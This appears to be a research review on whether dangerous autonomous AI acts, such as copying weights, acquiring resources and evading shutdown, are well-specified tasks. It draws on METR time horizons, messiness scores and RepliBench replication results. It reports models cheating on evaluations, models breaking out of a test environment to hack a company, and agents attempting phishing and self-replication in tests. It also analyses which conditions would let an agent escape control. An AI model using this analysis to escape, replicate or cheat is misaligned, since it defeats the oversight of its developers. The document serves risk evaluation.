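# Whether dangerous autonomous actions are themselves well-specified tasks

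## The claim that messy reality keeps AI agents safe, and the reply

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to pursue a goal over many steps. Companies now give agents programming and research work that would take a skilled person hours. AI safety researchers worry that an agent able to work that long without supervision might also be able to do things that nobody wants and that would be hard to reverse. It might acquire money and computing power, evade attempts to shut it down, or copy a model's weights to machines outside its developer's control. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run it. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download.

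AI agents do best when the goal is clear and a program can check the result, and worse on the loosely defined jobs that make up much of real work. This gap can look like a safety margin, because running a covert operation in the world seems like a clear case of a loosely defined job. The reply is that the dangerous acts are well defined. Copying a model's weights to a new machine, for example, has a clear test of success, which is whether the copy runs.

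### Benchmarks and time horizons

Much of the dispute concerns a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI models can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, and the longest take around thirty hours. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster without changing what it does. A program scores every attempt, with no human judge. The agents that attempt the tasks consist of a model and a "scaffold", the software that connects the model to its tools.

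From the results METR computes a time horizon: the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an agent completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Human time serves here as a measure of difficulty. It is not the time the agent takes. Kwa and colleagues timed professionals on most of the tasks, recorded how often each agent succeeded, and fitted a logistic curve, which one can write as

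p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were roughly five times shorter than at 50%. The curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so an agent with that ratio should still succeed about one time in five on tasks five times *longer* than its horizon. A twelve-hour horizon therefore does not mean reliable work up to twelve hours, and it does not mean failure beyond them.

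In early 2025 the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A year later Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave a figure of about twelve hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the benchmark had few tasks left that were hard enough to tell the best models apart. Of the 228 tasks it had by then, only five take people sixteen hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June 2026 METR declined to endorse any figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model had cheated on tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 if it excluded those runs, and over 270 if it counted cheating as success.

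METR published a revised measurement on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evaluations of public models on skills relevant to AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a digest of MIT Technology Review coverage, describes an enlarged suite with far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. It gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier plot and reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

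The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than any single model's horizon. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI models without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Difficulty was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, propagated the uncertainty in the human timings to the final figures. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis, but a systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

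### The safety-margin argument

Roughly, a task is well specified when it has a clear end state and a check on whether the agent has reached it, and messy when it lacks much of what makes benchmark tasks so tractable. The safety-margin argument is the claim that weakness on messy tasks keeps agents from dangerous autonomy even when their benchmark scores are high. In premise form:

1. Agents do much worse on messy tasks than on well-specified ones.
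2. Harmful autonomy is a messy task.
3. So benchmark scores, which come mostly from well-specified tasks, overstate the danger.

This claim is reconstructed from published arguments about other questions. The closest is in Naam (2026), *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay against forecasts of imminent superintelligence. Naam argues that mechanical scoring biases benchmarks towards "more cut and dry tasks" and away from the mess of real work. He extrapolates from an index of benchmark results to a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best models of September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate from work inside the company, which implies an estimate of about twelve minutes. The ratio is less certain than it looks because the 26.7 hours is a conversion from the index and not a METR measurement, but even a far smaller ratio would leave a large gap.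 Applying Naam's point to theft, concealment or self-copying requires a further step.

There is plenty of other evidence that agents do worse on messy tasks. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on a list of "messiness" factors and found that agents succeeded less often on the messier ones, even after allowing for length. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two models at the top of Epoch's own capabilities index. METR's November update included a task in which models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

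OpenAI and METR make a similar distinction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the priorities and judged which results to pursue. METR (2026), evaluating Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, called it a substantial step above an earlier model "on verifiable tasks" but thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

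The way developers train models may explain the gap. They rely partly on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This works best when a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the recent speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, where correctness is easy to verify automatically, and warns that progress on other kinds of task may not have sped up as much.

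This evidence does not show that the gap is permanent. Kwa and colleagues found that agents improved at similar rates on the messier and tidier halves of their tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates for research tasks that OpenAI staff delegated to agents. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight. The mix of tasks changed during that period, so some of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have also reached "borderline above the bar" on METR's evaluation-design task, while models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. Anyone who relies on the gap for safety therefore needs a current estimate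 of its size and should expect to revise it.

The premise that harmful autonomy is messy has far less published support. Kwa and colleagues come closest to supporting it when they list "self-replication and adaptation outside human control" among "dangerous, highly complex actions" that sufficiently capable AI could perform. But a complex task need not be messy. Making a trading program run thirty times faster is complex, but a scoring program can still grade the result.

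### The clear-goal argument

The clear-goal argument attacks at exactly this point. It uses the idea of a success condition, the state of the world that counts as having done the task:

1. Acquiring resources, evading shutdown and copying weights have checkable success conditions.
2. Agents that are good at well-specified tasks are good at whatever has such conditions.
3. So skill at well-specified tasks is enough for these acts.

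The conditions for success in all three acts are easy to state. An agent has acquired resources if it has funds it can spend or a machine that accepts its commands. It has evaded shutdown if it is still running after someone has tried to stop it. It has copied the weights if a complete copy is on another machine and responds to prompts. On this view, agents' poor evaluation design and misjudgment of philosophical arguments don't matter, because none of the three acts requires that sort of work.

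This argument is also a reconstruction, based on less source material. Epoch AI, writing about mathematics and code, explains the recent speed-up by saying that training can improve a skill when its results can be checked. If that is right, skills with checkable results should improve fastest, including harmful ones, though Epoch AI does not itself extend the argument to harmful acts. Kwa and colleagues discuss what longer horizons imply for dangerous capabilities, which would make little sense unless skill on automatically scored tasks carried over to some degree, but they do not claim that it carries over fully. Mawson (2026), in *AI breaks through to the other side*, reports a view among experts that rogue behaviour is a by-product of models relentlessly pursuing the tasks people gave them. If so, a harmful act can be a step in an ordinary assignment and have the same clear goal.

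Both arguments concern only an agent's ability to take dangerous actions. An agent with that ability might never attempt them, either unprompted or on a malicious user's orders.

### Breaking in, breaking out and full escape

News reports of "rogue AI" mix up events that require quite different things of an agent. Sourbut (2026) separates several types in the October essay *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, partly because people otherwise "end up talking past each other".

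Breaking *in* is gaining unauthorised access to someone's system, by technical means or by trickery. Human criminals do it every day, and Sourbut treats the damage as large but mostly manageable. Breaking *out*, in the plain sense, is getting past the limits of the environment an agent's operators have put it in, such as a sealed test environment. Both have happened, and they happened together when OpenAI's models left their test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. Sourbut treats full escape as still hypothetical, though "perhaps nearby". A fourth type, insider infiltration, also remains hypothetical in Sourbut's account.

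An agent can break out without fully escaping. It may be acting on computers all over the internet while the model behind it still runs on its developer's hardware, where the developer can switch it off. Full escape usually means that the model runs somewhere else, so the developer can no longer do this. The agent would need a copy of the weights, hardware to run it on, a way to pay for or keep that hardware, and enough concealment that nobody removed it. Researchers call the central part of this autonomous replication, in which an agent sets up working copies of a model on other machines and keeps them running without human help.

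A successful break-in is therefore good evidence that agents can break in, but weaker evidence that they can fully escape. The clear-goal argument also fits break-ins better than full escapes, because a break-in succeeds at a definite moment. A full escape succeeds only if the copy keeps running, and a copy that runs today may be gone by next week.

### What each side has to defend

Defenders of the clear-goal argument can grant that agents do much worse on messy tasks, because they deny that the dangerous acts are messy. The safety-margin argument therefore depends mostly on the premise that harmful autonomy is a messy task, which has the least published support. Defenders of that premise can accept that one can check whether a file has arrived, and still argue that getting it there, or operating in the weeks afterward, demands judgement that agents lack. They also have to show that agents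 do badly enough on messy tasks to provide a safety margin, since an agent that completes 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its users delegate is unreliable but still capable.

The claim that dangerous acts have checkable success conditions is easiest to defend for copying weights and hardest for evading shutdown, which has no obvious end point. The inference from a checkable condition to competence is harder to defend. Winning a national election has a checkable success condition, but nobody would infer that a gifted programmer can win one. A defender of the clear-goal argument must therefore show that the dangerous acts resemble benchmark tasks in other ways too. The resemblance may hold for only some of the acts. For example, an agent might be able to copy a model's weights but unable to keep the copy running for a month.

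## What makes a task well specified

A task is well specified if it has most or all of six properties: there is a clear test of success, the agent can run that test itself, it can see whether it is getting closer, it can start again when an attempt goes wrong, nobody is working against it, and the job is over when the test passes. Benchmark tasks usually have most of these properties. A task can have some without the others, and one that lacks several is called messy.

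### Six properties that come apart

A task has a *checkable end state* if someone who knew all the facts could say whether it was done without relying on taste. Factoring 8,051 has one, because anyone can multiply the proposed factors and check the product. Winning a lawsuit has one too, because the court enters a judgment for one side or the other. Writing a moving poem doesn't have one, because whether a poem is moving is a matter of taste.

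A task has *a check the agent can run itself* if the agent can easily find out, while still at work, whether it has succeeded. A task can have a checkable end state and still lack this, because the check may be available only to someone else. Suppose a burglar wants to take a painting without setting off a silent alarm. The success condition is clear, and the alarm company can verify it from its log. But the burglar can't tell whether the alarm has gone off, and so has no reason to hurry, change the plan or give up, even when any of these would help.

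*Signs of progress* let the agent tell a better attempt from a worse one before any attempt has succeeded. An engineer trying to make a program thirty times faster can see that a fivefold speedup is better than a twofold one. Factoring by trial and error mostly lacks such signs, because a failed guess rules out one candidate but doesn't show whether the guess was close. For example, the factors of 8,051 are 83 and 97, but dividing by 82 leaves a remainder of 15, while dividing by 7 leaves a remainder of only 1.

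A task has *free retries* if a failed attempt uses few resources and leaves the agent where it started. When factoring a number, trying a wrong factor takes a few seconds. Someone who loses a lawsuit may be able to appeal, but usually cannot bring the same claim again.

*No adapting opponent* means that nobody changes their behaviour to make the agent fail. A locked door is an obstacle but not an opponent, because it is as hard to open on the tenth try as on the first. A guard who hears the first nine tries is an opponent, since he will be waiting behind the door. So are the other side's lawyers in a lawsuit, who read every filing and answer it.

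Finally, a task has a *definite end* if nothing more can go wrong after some point. Factoring 8,051 is finished once someone has found the factors. Keeping a garden free of weeds never ends, though it has all the other properties: anyone, including the gardener, can spot a weed; a half-weeded bed looks half weeded; a weed missed today can be pulled tomorrow; and no opponent adapts to the gardener's habits. Staying hidden never ends either, and a single lapse can undo years of success.

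A lawsuit has a definite end and a result that both sides can read, but it also has a determined opponent and few chances to try again. A clear verdict doesn't make it easy to win. Even a task with all six properties can be hard. For example, finding the prime factors of a number with thousands of digits can be beyond any existing computer, though checking them is quick.

### How a cheap check helps in training

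In reinforcement learning, the reward comes from checking the model's solution. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* proposes that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it. It breaks verifiability into five conditions: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the solution's real quality, and ideally the check ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Inventing a new diet fails badly on speed, because anyone can do it in a minute but finding out whether the diet benefits people takes years. Trainers can sometimes make checking easier by preparing in advance, for instance by writing an answer key for a mathematics problem or test cases for a program.

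Wei also predicts that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify, and points out that most benchmarks so far have been easy to verify and have been solved. This record supports the prediction less than it seems to because, as Wei says, a hard-to-verify benchmark would be unlikely to become popular, so there are few to compare with. Even without the prediction, it is plausible that easy verification helps a model learn a task, since a model learns more from many clear scores than from a few doubtful ones.

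A checkable end state can help train an agent even if only the trainer can run the check. A trainer with a mock house could score simulated burglaries from the alarm log, and a burglar trained this way would do better in real houses without ever learning whether a real alarm had gone off. But somebody has to train the model on the task, or on one similar enough for the skill to carry over. Developers have strong reasons to reward good programming and little reason to reward theft or escape, so any improvement at harmful acts would mostly have to come from training on legitimate tasks that require the same skills. Wei's rule doesn't cover how far skills carry over from one task to another.

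### How it helps at work

A check that the agent can run also helps after training, because the agent can try something, see whether it worked, and try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, five independent attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one success. An agent that can recognise the successful attempt can submit it. An agent that can't must pick one of the five blindly, so its chance stays at 50%. The chance is also 50% if the first failure ends the task, as it may for the burglar. Repeated attempts therefore make an unreliable agent reliable only if it can check its own work and retry without penalty.

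Real attempts are not independent, however. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements that METR updated until at least May 2026, reports how OpenAI's GPT-5 did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Starting over would not have helped on the tasks it always failed. An agent that keeps failing such a task has to learn from the failure and do something different.

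Agents have become better at changing course when an action does not work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the revised version of METR's time-horizon paper, sorted 63 failed runs by cause. Repeating an action that did not work accounted for 12 of 31 failures by a late-2023 version of GPT-4, but only 2 of 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. Half of o1's failures came from abandoning the task too soon, often by submitting an answer without checking it. Kwa and colleagues also observed that all the models they tested often had trouble telling whether their solution was correct when they had neither clear feedback nor an easy way to verify it. Two of the hardest tasks for their length required the agent to work out a hidden function when every probe of it was costly.

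Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Ryan Greenblatt, April 2026) describes what agents can do in software engineering (SWE) when their work is easy to check. The agent builds a set of tests, then spends a very long time changing its program and rerunning them. Greenblatt tried this on two software projects that would take people somewhere between 3 and 30 years of labour, and the agents got through what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. They often set poor priorities, tended to consider themselves finished too early and wrote low-quality code, but because they kept iterating, these faults did not make the projects fail.

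From experience of this kind, Greenblatt estimates that the 50% time horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas than on METR's suite. The factor might exceed 100; Greenblatt had earlier expected about 4. A program scores METR's tasks too, so a checkable end state cannot explain the difference. Greenblatt distinguishes tasks that the agent can easily check, tasks that only a trainer or evaluator can easily check, and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. Agents' horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, many of which have no automatic score, are shorter than on METR's suite by a factor of only two or three. By this reckoning, an agent's horizon shrinks far more when it can no longer easily check its own work than when the evaluator can't either.

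These are one researcher's impressions, and Redwood Research presents them as tentative. The groups of tasks also differ in ways other than who can run the check. A project with a thousand tests divides into a thousand small jobs, which would help even an agent that was poor at long ones. Greenblatt also says the need for new ideas is a separate source of difficulty. On an AI research task that was easy to check but already well optimised, the agents made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress, mainly because they were not good at finding promising ideas or deciding which to pursue.

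Greenblatt's estimates also depend heavily on the required success rate. Greenblatt predicted that by the end of 2026 the horizon on these tasks would be years to decades at 50% reliability, but more like hours or days at 90%. When there is only one chance to succeed, the shorter horizon is more relevant than the longer one, which suits cases where failing half the time is acceptable.

### METR's messiness scores

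Kwa and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to measure how much such properties matter. They listed 16 "messiness" factors that they expected to make real work harder than their tasks and to affect how well agents do. Two METR contractors and a researcher judged which factors were present in each task, and the task's score was the number of factors present, from 0 to 16. They scored the 97 tasks from a suite called HCAST and seven eight-hour machine-learning research tasks, but not the tasks that take only seconds.

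Some of the definitions are quite exact. A task counts as allowing irreversible mistakes, for example, if a person at the 20th percentile of those with the right background would have more than a 20% chance of permanently lowering their best possible score during the first half of the work. Nine of the 16 factors correspond, at least roughly, to the absence of one of the six properties:

| Property | METR factors that indicate its absence |
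|---|---|
| Checkable end state | Scoring is not fully automatic; the agent does not know exactly how its work will be scored; the result must also serve an unstated purpose |
| A check the agent can run itself | The task provides no way to check an answer along the way |
| Signs of progress | It is hard to tell whether the agent's own actions caused an effect |
| Free retries | The agent cannot easily reset the task; irreversible mistakes are likely; a needed resource is limited and runs out |
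| No adapting opponent | An opponent exploits the agent's weaknesses |
| Definite end | None |

The other seven cover different kinds of difficulty: whether the task comes from real life, whether the environment changes on its own, and whether the agent must coordinate in real time, seek out information, handle an unusual constraint, modify itself or improve itself.

METR's tasks were fairly tidy, with an average messiness score of 3.2 and none above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, so ordinary professional work can be messier than any task they tested.

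To separate the effect of messiness from that of length, Kwa and colleagues compared agents' success rate on each HCAST task with the rate predicted from the task's length alone. Each additional point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8.1 percentage points lower. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length did not explain (R² = 0.251).

The line cannot extend to tasks with a messiness score of 12. It would put an agent's success rate on such a task about 71 percentage points below its rate on an average METR task, so an agent with an even chance on the average task would succeed less than 0% of the time. Kwa and colleagues offer the line only as a rough linear summary, and the data do not show how agents perform on tasks this messy.

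The narrow range also limits the finding that agents improved about as fast on messier tasks as on tidier ones. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. But no task in the messier group scored above 8, so the finding applies only to moderately messy software tasks.

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they chose messiness factors partly because models at the time seemed to struggle with them. This would exaggerate the effect of messiness on those models and make the messiness scores less informative about much later ones. The 8.1-point figure should therefore not be used to adjust the scores of late-2026 models. Longer tasks also tended to be messier, and very few short tasks were messy, which makes the effects of length and messiness harder to separate.

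What people find messy can be a poor guide to what will confuse an agent, as a small experiment in the same paper shows. In one HCAST task, the agent has to find a fact in a collection of local documents. Kwa and colleagues gave the files and folders meaningless names and removed the name of the relevant report from the instructions. People's average time rose from 24 minutes to 53, but o1's success rate also rose, from 34% to 50%. The original instructions had mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for exactly that phrase, found nothing because the document used a slightly different name, and guessed. Without the name, it searched more broadly. The experiment covered only one task and one model.

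The main weakness of the analysis, for the question of dangerous autonomy, is what the task suite leaves out. None of its tasks requires the agent to compete with people or other agents, although five involve writing code that can withstand an adversary. No messiness factor covers work without a definite end, since every METR task stops when the agent submits an answer or uses up its budget. The average drop in performance per point of messiness is therefore weak evidence of how much performance would drop if the agent faced a security team or had to stay hidden for a month. Kwa and colleagues suspect that their tasks differ systematically from economically valuable work, and "perhaps" also from the tasks that matter for assessing risk.

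### Passing the check without finishing the job

METR later studied the same problem by keeping the tasks fixed and changing how it scored them. Its *Research Update* (August 2025) tested an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The maintainers had written tests for each task, which the agent could not see. It passed them 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

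METR's staff then read 15 of the submissions and found none that the project could accept as it stood, including the four that had passed every test. All four had inadequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The reviewers estimated that passing submissions would need another 26 minutes of human work on average, about a third of the time the maintainers had spent on the whole task.

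A task can have a checkable end state that captures only part of what people want from it. METR's evidence for this comes from a tiny sample, an old model, and large shared projects, which have unusually strict standards. METR also saw the agent make partial progress on the softer requirements, and thought agents might be improving at these as quickly as at the core work, though still doing worse on them. In 2026 METR still cited the result as a reason not to read its time horizons as forecasts of which jobs AI can automate.

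The same discount does not apply to harmful acts, however. The submissions that passed failed mostly on things that matter to whoever maintains the code later, and a thief's code does not have to satisfy maintainers. If the code only has to work, an automatic test may come much closer to measuring actual success, and the 38% would be more informative than the zero.

### Whether difficulty has a single scale

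Time horizons and messiness scores both rank very different tasks on a single scale. In *The "Length" of "Horizons"*, Scholl (2025) doubts that such a scale exists. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it does not follow that Amundsen's achievement was three-fifths as hard. Digging a canal across Mexico by hand is physically hard, factoring an enormous number is computationally hard, and persuading Vladimir Putin to end a war is hard in yet another way. Scholl sees no reason to think that hours of human labour are a common unit for them all. According to Scholl, METR suggests that a one-month horizon could mark the point at which AI can do catastrophic harm to society. That inference has no basis if the tasks used to measure the horizon differ in kind from doing such harm.

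Scholl also objects to the kind of problem that gets into benchmarks. To write an automatic test, one must already know exactly what a solution would look like, and often how to measure progress towards it. Scholl argues that such problems tend to be easier because their solutions lie closer to what people already know. Developers can also train on them directly. For both reasons, benchmark scores would overstate what AI can do on other problems.

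Several commenters defended the time horizon as an observed regularity, comparing it to the smooth fall in a language model's error at predicting text as models grow. Researchers rely on that pattern even though nobody has a theory of why it holds or why it should matter for so many practical skills. Scholl answered that the pattern for model size has far more evidence behind it, and that it is unclear how much even that pattern helps predict when particular abilities will arrive. Another commenter objected that AI minds need not vary along the same lines as human ones, so the measure's failure to describe what set Isaac Newton apart is not a flaw.

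The messiness results came up as a partial answer to the complaint about benchmarks. Scholl had said that METR mostly checked whether agents could solve tasks by brute force. A co-author of the paper disputed this, and Scholl conceded and promised a correction, but still thought the checks were narrow for a measure meant to predict world-changing abilities. A reader sympathetic to Scholl made the sharper criticism that METR had no very messy tasks. Others cited METR's follow-up work outside software, where it also found roughly exponential growth, but at different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

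That last finding supports both sides. Exponential growth in many fields would mean that the trend in time horizons is not just a quirk of one set of software tasks. But if the levels differ by orders of magnitude, a twelve-hour horizon in software could correspond to minutes or to weeks in another field. The clear-goal argument depends on the level because it is about what agents can do now. Scholl's objection is hard to answer here, because a horizon measured on programming tasks does not measure how long an agent could evade the people looking for it.

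The same objection applies to messiness scores, and therefore to a hasty version of the safety-margin argument. METR's score gives equal weight to 16 dissimilar factors. One task could score 3 because it comes from real life, has an unusual constraint and requires some reading, and another because mistakes are permanent, the agent cannot check its work and an opponent is watching for errors. Few people would expect those two tasks to be equally hard.

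### A checkable end state is one property of six

The clear-goal argument relies only on a checkable success condition. But benchmark tasks usually have most of the other properties too, and good results on them do not show which properties the agents rely on. If Greenblatt is right, a large share of the agents' success depends on checking their own work and trying again. A harmful act could have a clear success condition but give an agent no chance to do either. It would then resemble the burglary more than the factoring problem, and skill at factoring would be poor evidence of whether an agent could carry it out.

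Defenders of the argument can still make their case one act at a time, by showing that a particular act has enough of the other properties too. The results may be uneven. An agent can verify for itself that it has finished copying a file, but it often can't verify whether anyone has noticed. METR (2026) found agents significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and modelling adversaries than at work that is easy to check, which is roughly what one would expect if the missing properties matter. But a missing property does not make an act impossible. In METR's data, each point of messiness lowered the success rate modestly, and an agent that fails most of the time may still do serious harm when it succeeds.

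How well specified a harmful act is also depends partly on what each side has prepared, so the six properties are not fixed features of the act. A burglar who builds a replica of the house with the same alarm can practise as often as necessary and read the log after every attempt. The burglar can then check the result and retry without penalty on every attempt except the final one, in the real house. Defenders can make the act less well specified by making alarms silent or by locking an account after one wrong password. The intruder's preparation is limited by what the intruder knows, so a burglar who does not know that the house has a silent alarm will not put one in the replica.

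## Splitting replication into scored tasks, and whether the parts add up

Nobody can responsibly let an agent loose on the internet to see whether it copies itself and survives, so evaluators have mostly tested agents on component tasks, each a separately scored step of the larger operation. End-to-end tests, in which the agent must carry out all the steps in one run, are harder to build and came later. Component tasks make a vague fear measurable, but their scores cover only the individual steps. Showing that an agent could complete the whole operation takes further argument.

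### The first attempt, in 2023

The danger is usually called "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA), a term from *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* by Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), who worked at the Alignment Research Center on the team that later became METR. They define an AI system as capable of ARA to the extent that it can do four things by itself: make money, turn money or other resources into computing power, install its own weights and scaffolding on new systems and improve them, and recognise when a strategy is failing and switch to another. They left out stealing the weights because they wanted a threshold that would still help to bound the risk if someone else had already leaked or stolen them.

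Kinniment and colleagues built four agents, three on versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, and gave each of them 12 tasks. One of the easiest was to search a computer's files for a password. Others were to set up a Bitcoin wallet, install an open-source language model on a rented server, and write a new agent. The two hardest were to obtain a student's university password with a deceptive email and to retrain a small language model to handle longer texts. The student had agreed to take part, and the researchers intercepted any emails. They considered these two tasks nearly as difficult as autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). When an agent refused on ethical grounds, a human overseer edited out the refusal and let the run continue, because the aim was to measure ability, not willingness.

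The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They could often propose a plausible plan and carry out many of its steps, but they consistently failed to overcome difficulties. In the password task, one agent researched the wrong person, who had the same name as the student. It then made an unconvincing copy of the university's login page and got stuck on a web-hosting company's sign-up form, where it repeatedly clicked the wrong thing. Another agent had to make sure its controlling program would restart after a crash. It guessed where the program was instead of looking, then tested its work with a command that would have shut the agent down if the real program had been on that machine.

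Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from capable of ARA, but they did not rule it out for the next generation. One reason was that the released version of GPT-4 completed three more of the tasks than an earlier version, after extra training that OpenAI intended to make it more helpful and less harmful, not better at replicating. Each agent tried each task only once, so a difference of three tasks is weak evidence, but it suggests that ordinary training can improve skills that replication also requires. The clear-goal argument depends on skill at legitimate tasks carrying over to harmful ones in this way.

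### RepliBench

In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *RepliBench*, a much larger set of tasks. Black, Stickland and colleagues (2025) divided replication into four domains, which contain 20 task families and 86 tasks. They used a variant of fault tree analysis, a method in which engineers start from an accident and work backwards to the conditions that would produce it.

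| Domain | Example of a task family | How models did in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Move a model's weights to another server past security of varying strength | Succeeded against simple security, struggled against more realistic defences |
| Obtaining resources | Open a cloud-computing account; pass an identity check | Good at buying computing power and handling cryptocurrency; failed the identity check completely |
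| Replicating onto compute | Set up copies across a network of machines that can then do the same | Struggled |
| Persistence | Build a control system for a network of machines to a fixed specification | Struggled to set up robust, lasting deployments |

The main measure was pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 when tested on only the hardest variant of each. The paper counts five models, while AISI's *RepliBench* announcement counts seven and gives 65 tasks in its text but 86 in a caption. The paper's counts are safer to use, and the headline scores are the same in both.

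Models did best at what AISI calls tasks with well-defined interfaces, such as finding their way around a cloud provider's website. This fits the idea that agents do well on well-specified tasks, but the failures fit it less well. Models failed at the identity check and at building a control system to a fixed specification, even though both have a clear pass or fail and evaluators had already removed most of the messiness. The poor scores in 2025 were therefore mostly evidence that the models lacked particular skills, not that messiness protects anyone. AISI expected scores on the identity check to rise substantially with later models, because image generation had improved since the tests.

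Turning replication into tasks also leaves some of it out. RepliBench has no separate domain for the last of the four abilities in the 2023 definition, which is noticing that a strategy has failed and finding another. The hard tasks require some of this ability, but only within a problem that an evaluator has already chosen and described. An agent at large would have to decide for itself that it needed a control system, and what kind. This gap affects the persistence domain most. The danger is that a copy stays out of human control for months, with no definite end, but the task is to build something that passes a test the same day. AISI also simulated outside services where it could, and a simulated payment company will not notice an odd pattern of purchases a week later and close the account.

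### Scores since then

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives later results for 11 of the 20 families. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models were still best at the early stages (obtaining money and computing power) and worst at the later ones (setting up copies and keeping access to the machines). AISI thought the models unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, where an agent would have to complete several actions in sequence without anyone noticing.

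The scores come from the third quarter of 2025, so they are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. The more durable finding is how fast the scores rose, from under 5% to over 60% in about two and a half years. Any safety argument that relied on models failing these tasks was soon out of date.

AISI's work on hacking hints at how quickly models can go from completing parts of an attack to completing a whole one. The same AISI report describes a simulated network in which an attacker must reach nine goals, and gives results for the first three. Models increasingly reached the easiest of the three but seldom the other two, even though AISI scored each goal in isolation. By spring 2026, within months of a report that models struggled with multi-stage attacks, AISI was reporting that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to solve one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations from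 end to end. The two results may concern different simulations, and an attack, unlike staying hidden, has a definite end.

### What a failed part shows, and what a passed part shows

In its work on RepliBench, AISI reasons that if replication requires every one of a set of abilities, an agent that lacks any of them can't replicate. But AISI says that success on every component task would not guarantee success at replication, because the agent would also have to combine the abilities in the right order while conditions change. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that even a perfect score would not guarantee that a model could replicate, or show that it would try to do so spontaneously. Kinniment and colleagues used similar reasoning in 2023 when they chose tasks easier than ARA, so that any agent capable of ARA would probably solve most or all of them.

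The inference supports what AISI calls an inability-based safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing. This is a modest and sound use of the tests, provided that the parts really are necessary. Some of RepliBench's parts are necessary only for one route to replication. An open-weight model doesn't need to extract its weights, and an agent that cannot pass an identity check might find a human to pass it, or use money and machines that don't require one. AISI makes the inference only "under the model we are considering", and this qualification matters because an agent that fails the listed tasks might still escape by a route nobody listed.

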